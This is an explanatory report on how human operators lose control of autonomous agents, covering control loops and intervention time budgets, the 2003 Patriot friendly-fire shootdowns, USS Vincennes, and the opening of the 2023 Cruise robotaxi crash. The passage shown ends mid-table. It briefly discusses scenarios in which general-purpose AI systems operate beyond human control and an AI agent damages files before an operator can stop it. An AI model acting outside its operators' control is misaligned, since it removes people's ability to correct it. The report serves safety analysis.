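# How operators lose control of autonomous agents in high-stress operations

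## What it means to control an autonomous agent only in part

An autonomous agent is a machine or computer program that performs a task by itself once somebody has started it. Examples include a household thermostat, an air-defence battery in automatic mode, a driverless taxi, and an AI program with access to somebody's email. The operator is the person or team responsible for directing or supervising the agent while it runs, whether from beside it or from several time zones away. Very often the operator has only partial control, meaning they can influence the agent but cannot fully see, direct or stop what it does in the time available.

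Partial control usually does no harm. A thermostat left running while its owner is out may let the house get a little too cold. Partial control becomes dangerous when the agent is heavy, fast, armed or able to destroy irreplaceable things, and when events move faster than the operator can follow. People accept the danger for practical reasons. Rockets arrive too quickly for a gunner to aim at each one, radio carries badly under water, and a taxi company saves very little on drivers if it pays a remote driver for each car.

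### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) uses "loss of control" for any situation in which an autonomous system no longer behaves as its operator intended. By that definition, an operator can lose control for two seconds and then regain it. A car that rolls five metres past where its operator wanted it to stop is out of control for those five metres, which is far enough to kill someone.

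AI policy papers mostly use "loss of control" in a narrower sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios are hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately adopts the same wording because it excludes everything short of catastrophe. Damage that an AI agent does before anyone can step in falls under reliability instead, along with fabricated information and flawed code, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of the report.

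Sources differ on what counts as loss of control. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model and does not require the loss to be permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the literature never explains what control is, and reports a proposal to classify cases by severity and persistence.

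The two axes are useful because an incident can score low on persistence and high on severity, as when an operator regains control within a minute but someone has already died. Remote operators of weapons, vehicles and software agents have to deal with momentary losses of this kind. These losses are weak evidence for or against the lasting loss of human control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

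### The control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop. For example, a person in an office might watch a delivery vehicle through its cameras. When the cameras pick up a shape ahead, the vehicle's software streams the video over a mobile network, and it appears on the operator's screen a fraction of a second later. The operator notices the shape, recognizes a child on a scooter, foresees that the child will cross, and decides to brake. The operator presses a key, which sends a command back to the vehicle. The software accepts the command and the vehicle brakes. The sensors then register the result, and the loop starts again. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A remote operator gets nearly all of it through the screen.

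Barrett and colleagues use the same model of a control loop, which they took from a method of accident analysis long used in safety-critical industries. The loop has a controller, actuators that carry out its commands, a process under control, and sensors that report back to the controller. On this view, a system is safe when the loop keeps the process within set limits. The loop can fail to do this even when every part works as designed, because the fault may lie in how the parts interact.

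An autonomous agent runs its own control loop inside the operator's. It senses, selects an action and carries it out many times a second, while the operator's loop takes seconds or minutes to complete, so the agent acts without the operator in between.

### Degrees of control

How much of the loop the person occupies varies a great deal.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
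|---|---|---|
| Remote driving (teleoperation) | Steers and brakes the machine directly | The machine has no driver and falls back on a preset behaviour |
| Human in the loop | Decides on a given action before the agent takes it | The agent waits |
| Remote assistance | Answers the machine's questions or suggests a path while it drives itself | The machine goes on, waits or stops, depending on its design |
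| Human on the loop | Watches, and may veto or interrupt | The agent acts |
| Goal only | Sets the task and its limits beforehand | The agent acts until it finishes or runs out of fuel, ammunition or permissions |

The right-hand column matters most in an emergency, because that is when the person is likely to be late, overloaded or cut off. Designers have to choose in advance the agent's fallback behaviour, which is what it does by default when it is unsure, has crashed or has lost contact. Scharre distinguished three rules for armed vehicles that lose their link. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may pick new targets, so it has a human in the loop only while the radio works.

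The labels in the table describe who has the authority to intervene, not whether that person is able to. Scharre gave the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel. The wheel is a real safeguard when the car is slow and the person is attentive, but it offers only an "illusion of control" when an inattentive person is in dense traffic at highway speed, even though the person's authority is the same. More authority can even reduce the ability to intervene. Remote driving gives the person full authority, so it depends on the communications link more than any other arrangement does.

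An operator's ability to stop an agent also depends on where the off switch is. The crews of the self-firing defensive guns that Scharre described were on the same ship or base as the weapon, had a wired connection to it, and could disable it by hand. A remote supervisor has only software to work with, and the intrusion or fault that makes the agent misbehave may also block the command to stop. An external stop is valuable because it halts the agent without relying on it to receive and carry out a command.

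### The time budget

Part of the question of ability is plain arithmetic. The time budget runs from the first sign of danger to the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. The link delay is the time that images take to reach the operator plus the time that commands take to reach the machine. An intervention can succeed only if

link delay + time the person needs ≤ time budget

where the person's share covers noticing, understanding, choosing and pressing the key.

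In a hypothetical example, a vehicle is moving at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). Images take 0.2 s to reach the operator, and commands take 0.2 s to travel back. The operator reacts in 1.5 s, a round figure for someone paying attention, and the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second.

- Distance before the brakes act: 8 × (0.2 + 1.5 + 0.2) = 15.2 m
- Braking distance: 8² ÷ (2 × 5) = 6.4 m
- Distance needed to stop: 21.6 m

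If a hazard appears 15 m ahead, the vehicle hits it at full speed, because it covers the 15 m just before the brakes begin to work. Stopping takes 6.4 m, so the brakes would have to engage within the first 8.6 m, which the vehicle covers in slightly under 1.1 s. The loop takes 1.9 s. No amount of alertness during those 1.5 seconds changes the result.

Driving at 6 m/s instead of 8 would prevent the collision, because the vehicle would then stop in exactly the 15 m available, even over the slow link. An automatic onboard brake that reacts in 0.2 s would also prevent it, stopping the vehicle from its original speed in 8 m. Removing the link delay would not be enough, since the vehicle would still need 18.4 m to stop and would hit the hazard at almost 6 m/s. In this example, whoever set the speed limit had more control over the outcome than the person at the screen.

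Suppose a software agent deletes one file every two seconds, and its operator needs half a minute to notice, understand the problem and send a stop command. The agent will have deleted fifteen files by the time the operator sends the command. Scharre used the term "damage potential" for the harm an agent could do after it goes wrong and before a person can correct it. Damage potential increases with the hazard of the task, the speed of the agent's actions and the delay before correction. A weapon's ammunition and range limit its damage potential.

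### Five conditions for a useful intervention

Time is only one of the things an operator needs. A useful intervention has five conditions:

1. The operator sees the problem.
2. The operator judges it rightly.
3. The operator decides in time.
4. The command arrives.
5. The agent's response is safe.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis from the standpoint of companies that develop advanced AI, has a similar list of places where a control loop can break. The controller may take a wrong action despite correct feedback. The feedback may be corrupt, late or false. Something may block a correct command, or the process may receive the command and not respond as expected. The list includes lateness only as a defect of the feedback. For remote operators, slow action should be listed separately, since a person can have perfect information and still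 be too slow. The agent's response also matters, because a prompt and correct order to stop does little good if the vehicle halts on a railway crossing.

The intervention fails if any one of its five steps fails. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed in 0.95⁵ of cases, or about 77%, so an arrangement whose parts all do well in testing can still fail in nearly one emergency out of four. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 59% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

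The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the work is calm nine-tenths of the time, when each step succeeds 98% of the time, and stressful the other tenth, when each step succeeds only 68% of the time. The average per step is still 95%, but the whole chain now succeeds about 83% of the time, more often than before, because the failures bunch together. The chain succeeds about 90% of the time in calm periods, when operators seldom need to intervene, but only about 15% of the time in stressful ones.

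Failures bunch because one cause can damage several steps. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single event disables several safeguards that had looked independent. A flood of alarms hides the one that matters and uses up the time operators have to think about it. An enemy who jams a radio band cuts off both the operator's view of the situation and the stop command. When many vehicles get into difficulty at once, their requests queue up for the same few people over the same network. An emergency is also unusual, so the agent may be outside the conditions in which its makers tested it, which makes its response to a command harder to predict.

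### What automation does to the operator

Seeing, judging and deciding in time all depend on the operator, and automation changes what the operator is good at. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem with examples mostly from process plants and some from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

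Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants that made operators keep a written log found that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Bainbridge considered it impossible for a person to monitor a computer that makes the decisions because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person can. No person can check in real time that the computer is deciding correctly, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

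Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the process starts behaving strangely and they have to take control. The expert also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the fault until it is too late to correct. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

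She also drew a conclusion about time that fits the inequality above. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can run on safely for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. An aircraft can't simply be shut down in flight, because somebody or something has to stabilise it.

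Her paper reports no original experiment and is about trained staff a short walk from their machinery. Remote operators are in some respects worse off because they cannot hear or feel the machine. The vigilance result also applies to quiet displays, whereas a person who fields requests from a whole fleet has too much to look at and fails in a different way. Still, her argument rests on how attention, memory and skill work, and none of it is specific to chemical plants.

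### Two expectations about the human in the loop

Although people supervise autonomous agents poorly, Scharre argued that they are worth keeping because they limit the consequences of a failure even when they don't prevent it.

He illustrated this with four weapons that attack radar stations, two real and two imaginary. The HARM is a missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, picks out a radar by itself and dives into it. The imaginary weapons are drones that carry several missiles each, and only one of them asks a person before every strike. If all four had the same fault and mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM or the drone that asks might destroy one wrong target before its operator stopped launching or approving strikes. Operators could stop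 launching Harpies but might be unable to recall those already in the air. The drone that does not ask could continue until it ran out of missiles, and every other drone with the same software would have the same fault. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time.

The person acts as a circuit breaker, stopping one error from leading to the next. According to Scharre, this requires that the operator have enough information to make a decision, not approve requests without scrutiny, and be trained for an active role. He also conceded that speed can remove the benefit, citing fast chess, in which a human partner with 30 to 60 seconds per move adds nothing to the computer's play and may introduce errors.

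The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva was less hopeful. Its 2016 paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* argued that human-machine teams will not, on their own, prevent unintended harm. The paper relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents", which held that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble in one part passes straight to the next. Even rare errors add up over many encounters. A weapon that misidentifies a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters will do so about a hundred times in a million.

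Scharre accepted all of that. He used Perrow's theory himself, and he took part in the expert meeting that UNIDIR convened for its paper. He and UNIDIR differ on what a person adds to such a system. Scharre sees the person as slack, a pause between one action and the next. UNIDIR pointed out that a human backup is also one more component, which brings new interactions and may encourage everyone else to take risks. In practice, a machine changes human work and often makes it more demanding, though designers tend to assume it simply replaces part of that work. Surprises become likely when the agent acts without a fresh instruction, the operator's understanding of how it works has gaps, and feedback about what it will do next is weak. A remote operator can easily face all three conditions at once. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may also turn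 the approval meant to interrupt the system into a reflex.

Students of "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, hold that good design and constant training and worry about failure can keep very dangerous work very safe. Scharre cited the United States Navy, which lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme. By 2003 it had lost one more, which the programme had not certified. He doubted that many armed forces could do the same. UNIDIR doubted that a careful human culture helps much when the agent operates largely out of people's sight, and added that safety always competes with other aims. For example, a commander may prefer radio silence to a video feed.

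UNIDIR also pointed out that an operator who has the authority to intervene but not the ability will look responsible after an accident, and may become a scapegoat for a system that nobody in that position could have controlled.

The two positions are largely compatible, since Scharre wrote mainly about the harm that follows an initial error and UNIDIR mainly about whether harm happens at all. Either could still be wrong. Scharre's argument would be weaker if operators with the power of approval let the same error repeat, or if their intervention made things worse. It also requires a gap between one harmful act and the next, and there is none when a vehicle is already dragging or crushing something. UNIDIR's claim is easier to defend, because hardly anyone maintains that a human in the loop is sufficient alone, and UNIDIR did not estimate how often supervision fails. Its warning would matter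 less if operators had a long record of catching errors before anyone was harmed. Accident files are unlikely to show such a record, because when an operator steps in successfully, there is usually no accident to investigate.

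## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, United States Army crews with Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, ten days apart, and killed all three people on board. Both times the software had reported an incoming enemy missile that did not exist, and the battery fired even though people with the authority to hold fire were at their posts.

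### How a battery finds and engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, which is a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. Several batteries answer to one battalion headquarters, whose command post combines their reports and passes down orders.

When the radar picks up an object, the software follows it as a "track" and classifies it by comparing its flight with stored criteria for different threats. One criterion is the response to an electronic challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The battery transmits a coded question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The software treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on the screen. In *Blue On Blue*, Robert Riggs (2004),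 a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, reports that the crew can also open a page of flight data that shows whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

The operator's role in firing a Patriot missile depends on the operating mode, as the engineering psychologist John Hawley explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) after more than 35 years of work with the system. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (human on the loop). The operator can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley considered automatic mode close to all-or-nothing because it gave the crew few opportunities to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

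Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley had heard anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but the crews shot none down, and the Army came away with more confidence in automatic mode than he thought it deserved.

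### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 as it was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was slightly below 18,000 feet. The most detailed official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

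The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The stored criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq. A Tornado starting its descent into Ali Al Salem met these criteria. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and fired, in line with their rules.

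The aircraft did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures did not set off the cockpit warning. The procedure for returning with a failed IFF could not help the crew because they believed theirs was working. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but had never loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure would presumably have prevented both replies.

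The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to battalion headquarters and relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the traffic would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The Ministry of Defence described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the soldiers were working on their own, not that the software was.

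The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the best way to check the classification, and it required no new equipment. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. Waiting also carries a risk, because if the track is a real anti-radiation missile, the crew may lose the radar and their lives. Whether to take that risk depends on how likely such a missile is, and these soldiers had learned about generic threats, not Iraqi ones. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

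Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, put the decision time for the Tornado at less than ten seconds, compared with the British board's one minute. The difference matters because a person can open a page of flight data and think about it in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The one-minute figure is better because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley gave his number in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The two figures may also measure from different starting points.

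The Times placed the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. Covering that distance in a minute would require a speed of 960 miles per hour, which is faster than sound and implausible for an aircraft coming in to land. At 500 miles per hour, it would have taken nearly two minutes. If the distance is right, the wrong classification may have both given the crew a reason to fire and made them think they had less time than they did.

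American and British investigators shared their evidence but described the cause differently. United States Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports its finding that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent. The British board listed the IFF as one of eight contributory factors. The others included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the route that planners had given returning aircraft without allowing for the Patriots underneath.

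### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first, using a HARM, the radar-seeking missile in Scharre's comparison of weapons. Central Command told Fox News that the missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt no one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, recorded that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. The anti-radiation missile attack that Patriot crews feared did happen once, but the missile was American and a human pilot had chosen the target.

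By then Patriot operators had already seen their system display missiles that did not exist. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs was in a battalion operations centre when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had earlier had the same problem with false tracks. An internal Army report, which Riggs obtained through a think tank, included a complaint that nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait about it.

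After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a human in the loop but did not change the system's fallback behaviour.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a battery reported a ballistic missile and battalion headquarters labelled it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported it and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Hawley writes that the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, the tactical director, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The Patriot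 missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command instead held that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Riggs supports Hawley, reporting from unnamed sources that an officer ordered the launchers readied and two missiles launched before anyone could check the flight data. The exact sequence may never be certain, because Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. If Hawley's version is right, the safeguard introduced after the first accident helped cause the second, because it meant that ordering the launchers readied caused them to fire.

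The sources also disagree about what the radar showed. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He believed that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, found no missile and homed in on the nearest aircraft. He thought the crew may not have known they were shooting at a plane, since there was no plane where they were looking.

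On either account, agreement between the two batteries should not have made everybody more confident, but it did. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile once in a hundred cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together once in ten thousand cases. If interference or a shared software fault misleads both, they may be wrong together nearly once in a hundred, and the second report adds almost no evidence. The Defense Science Board found that the means of matching tracks from different sensors was "simply not there".

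Two batteries held their fire, according to Riggs's sources. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for White's flight leader change to a missile and had orders to launch. Its officers had more time and used it to examine the flight data, and the flight leader's jet survived. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with battalion and had permission to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The testimony is anonymous, but if it is accurate, it supports Scharre's claim that people can keep one error from becoming many. But the officers' distrust came only after two aircraft had been lost, and the change made after the first loss did not prevent the second.

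### Training, trust and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked researchers about vigilance. He described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory assigned the question to Hawley and his colleagues, who spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

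The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol, sent the challenge and acted within the minute they had, so a lapse of vigilance in the ordinary sense explains little of what happened. They failed first at the second of the five conditions for a useful intervention, which is judging the problem correctly. Hawley traced this misjudgment to years of decisions by other people. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the developers had not fully fixed the fault, and information about it had not reached the training courses. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

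Training consisted largely of drills, which crews could perform well without understanding how the software classified targets. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley identified automation bias, which researchers have also produced in laboratory experiments. But he warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army taught and rewarded.

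Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguished "actual" human oversight from oversight that is merely "theoretical". They reserved the term "positive human control" for decisions to fire or hold fire that come from conscious problem solving, which excludes following the machine's recommendation without question. By this definition, a crew that can veto a launch and knows how to do so may still lack positive control over it. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He had seen developers claim to meet the Pentagon's requirement for positive human control with little more than a person sitting at the console.

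This was a case study, not an experiment, and it was written after the outcome was known. Hawley had also argued against the automatic mode for years, which could have shaped what he noticed. But he had described the same dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, so hindsight cannot fully explain his conclusions. The Defense Science Board, whose task force finished its work some months before the laboratory reported to Vane, reached much the same view. It listed three shortfalls: the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises; air-defence systems did not share a common picture; and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit a war with so many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

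### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so the Army laboratory's report gives Patriot's rate of fratricide, the military term for killing one's own side, as 18% of engagements.

The figure is the share of Patriot's targets in this war that were friendly, not the chance that a Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft passing overhead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The figure is also a poor guide to the next war, because it is based on only eleven engagements. With one mistake fewer it would have been 10%, and with one more, 25%. A standard 95% confidence interval for two out of eleven runs from about 2% to 52%, but it assumes that engagements are independent trials with a constant risk.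 That assumption fails here because the Army changed its procedures after the first loss. The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired a hundred missiles at defended areas and Patriot crews had engaged them all, the same two errors would have produced a rate of 2%.

The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with the 41,000 sorties and calculated a ratio of friendly to enemy objects of about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a very rare error can produce more false alarms than real ones. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, and each of the nine real missiles also produced a track, more than 95% of the missile symbols on Patriot screens were false. Nearly all of the false tracks ended without a launch. Crews may have prevented some launches, some tracks may have vanished by themselves, and some launchers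 may not have been ready. Nobody has published a count of how often each of these happened.

### The case for automatic fire

All nine engagements of ballistic missiles seem to have worked. The Defense Science Board counted eight as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as probable. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command counted another six missiles that crews or software let pass because they were going to land where they would do no harm.

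A crew working by hand might not have matched Patriot's record of nine out of nine. A ballistic missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second, and the battery has to predict its path, choose a launcher and time the interception. Hawley, for all his criticism, accepted that people cannot take part in each of those steps, and that a crew facing many missiles at once could do harm by trusting the automation too little. Intelligence officers had warned the crews to expect chemical warheads. The board added that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, so the record is not evidence that Patriot would have coped with a heavier attack.

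The argument for automatic fire applies more strongly to White's death than to the loss of the Tornado. The false track that led to White's death looked like a ballistic missile, the one threat for which automatic fire is hard to replace. A battery shot down the Tornado under a self-defence rule against anti-radiation missiles, when the crew had about a minute to decide. Requiring a deliberate human decision before firing at anti-radiation missiles, while leaving ballistic missiles to the computer, would have exposed the batteries to some risk but would not have affected their main task.

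After the second loss, the Air Force tightened its restrictions much further and required Patriot crews to get its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley judged this impractical against ballistic missiles because asking often takes longer than the time available, and said it took Patriot "out of the fight". No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the new rule would have weakened the defence against them.

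### USS Vincennes

People can also make mistakes when they identify aircraft themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

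The ship's Aegis combat system had the right data. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recordings that the airliner had climbed steadily along its assigned airway and had been transmitting a civilian IFF code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending, and one reported a military code. The captain had just under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Investigators thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably distorted how the crew read their instruments.

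The captain of Vincennes had most of what the Patriot crews lacked, including a room full of specialists, good sensors, contact with other ships and several times as long to decide. His crew also needed his approval to fire. The ship still shot down an airliner, which suggests that more human control alone may not have prevented the Patriot losses. The Patriot crews accepted a false classification, while people on Vincennes replaced true readings with false ones. In both cases, someone who did not already believe in the attack might have prevented the shootdown by quickly checking the object's speed or height. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the airliner was no threat to his own ship.

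Later cases suggest that neither modern equipment nor human judgement has removed the problem. When USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, the watch team did not clearly understand which of their identification displays were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relayed reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles. Officials have not confirmed this, but if it is true, one person made the same mistake three times in a single engagement and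 did not act as the human circuit breaker Scharre describes.

### What changed after 2003

The British remedies dealt mainly with the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a live IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these and the inquiry's other recommendations.

The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a truck to a larger command post at battalion level, the Fire Coordination Center. Hawley compared it to the combat information centre on Navy Aegis cruisers, the kind of room from which the crew of Vincennes had mistakenly shot down an airliner. He criticised earlier reviews of Patriot for ignoring that case.

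When the Army tested the new arrangement with soldiers in 2006, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley had warned beforehand that the test crews were not learning what they needed, so the software, the crews' preparation, or both may have been at fault. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than current training provided, but the request to release the new version reported that all was well.

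By 2017 Hawley saw improvements. The Army accepted that Patriot was not always right, had added oversight to firing decisions, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question a classification. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. But training was not substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially in unscripted situations they had not practised.

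## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath. She reached hospital in critical condition and survived. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to hold fire, but the people supervising the taxi had no chance to keep it from pulling forward, because it was moving again before the collision appeared on their screens.

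The car was empty and belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had been charging for driverless rides in the city since 2022. Remote assistance workers in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, each used three screens to monitor the cars and suggested routes to any that got stuck, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024).

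Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's (2024) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that examined the company's dealings with regulators, and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise commissioned both and blacked out much of Exponent's analysis. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* complains that readers cannot even learn how many cameras the car had. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines of the two documents. Koopman, who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, advised readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

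### The crash second by second

The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman. They come from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's reading of its graphs.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the lane of a Nissan driving beside it | 13.5 mph |
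| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and a turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
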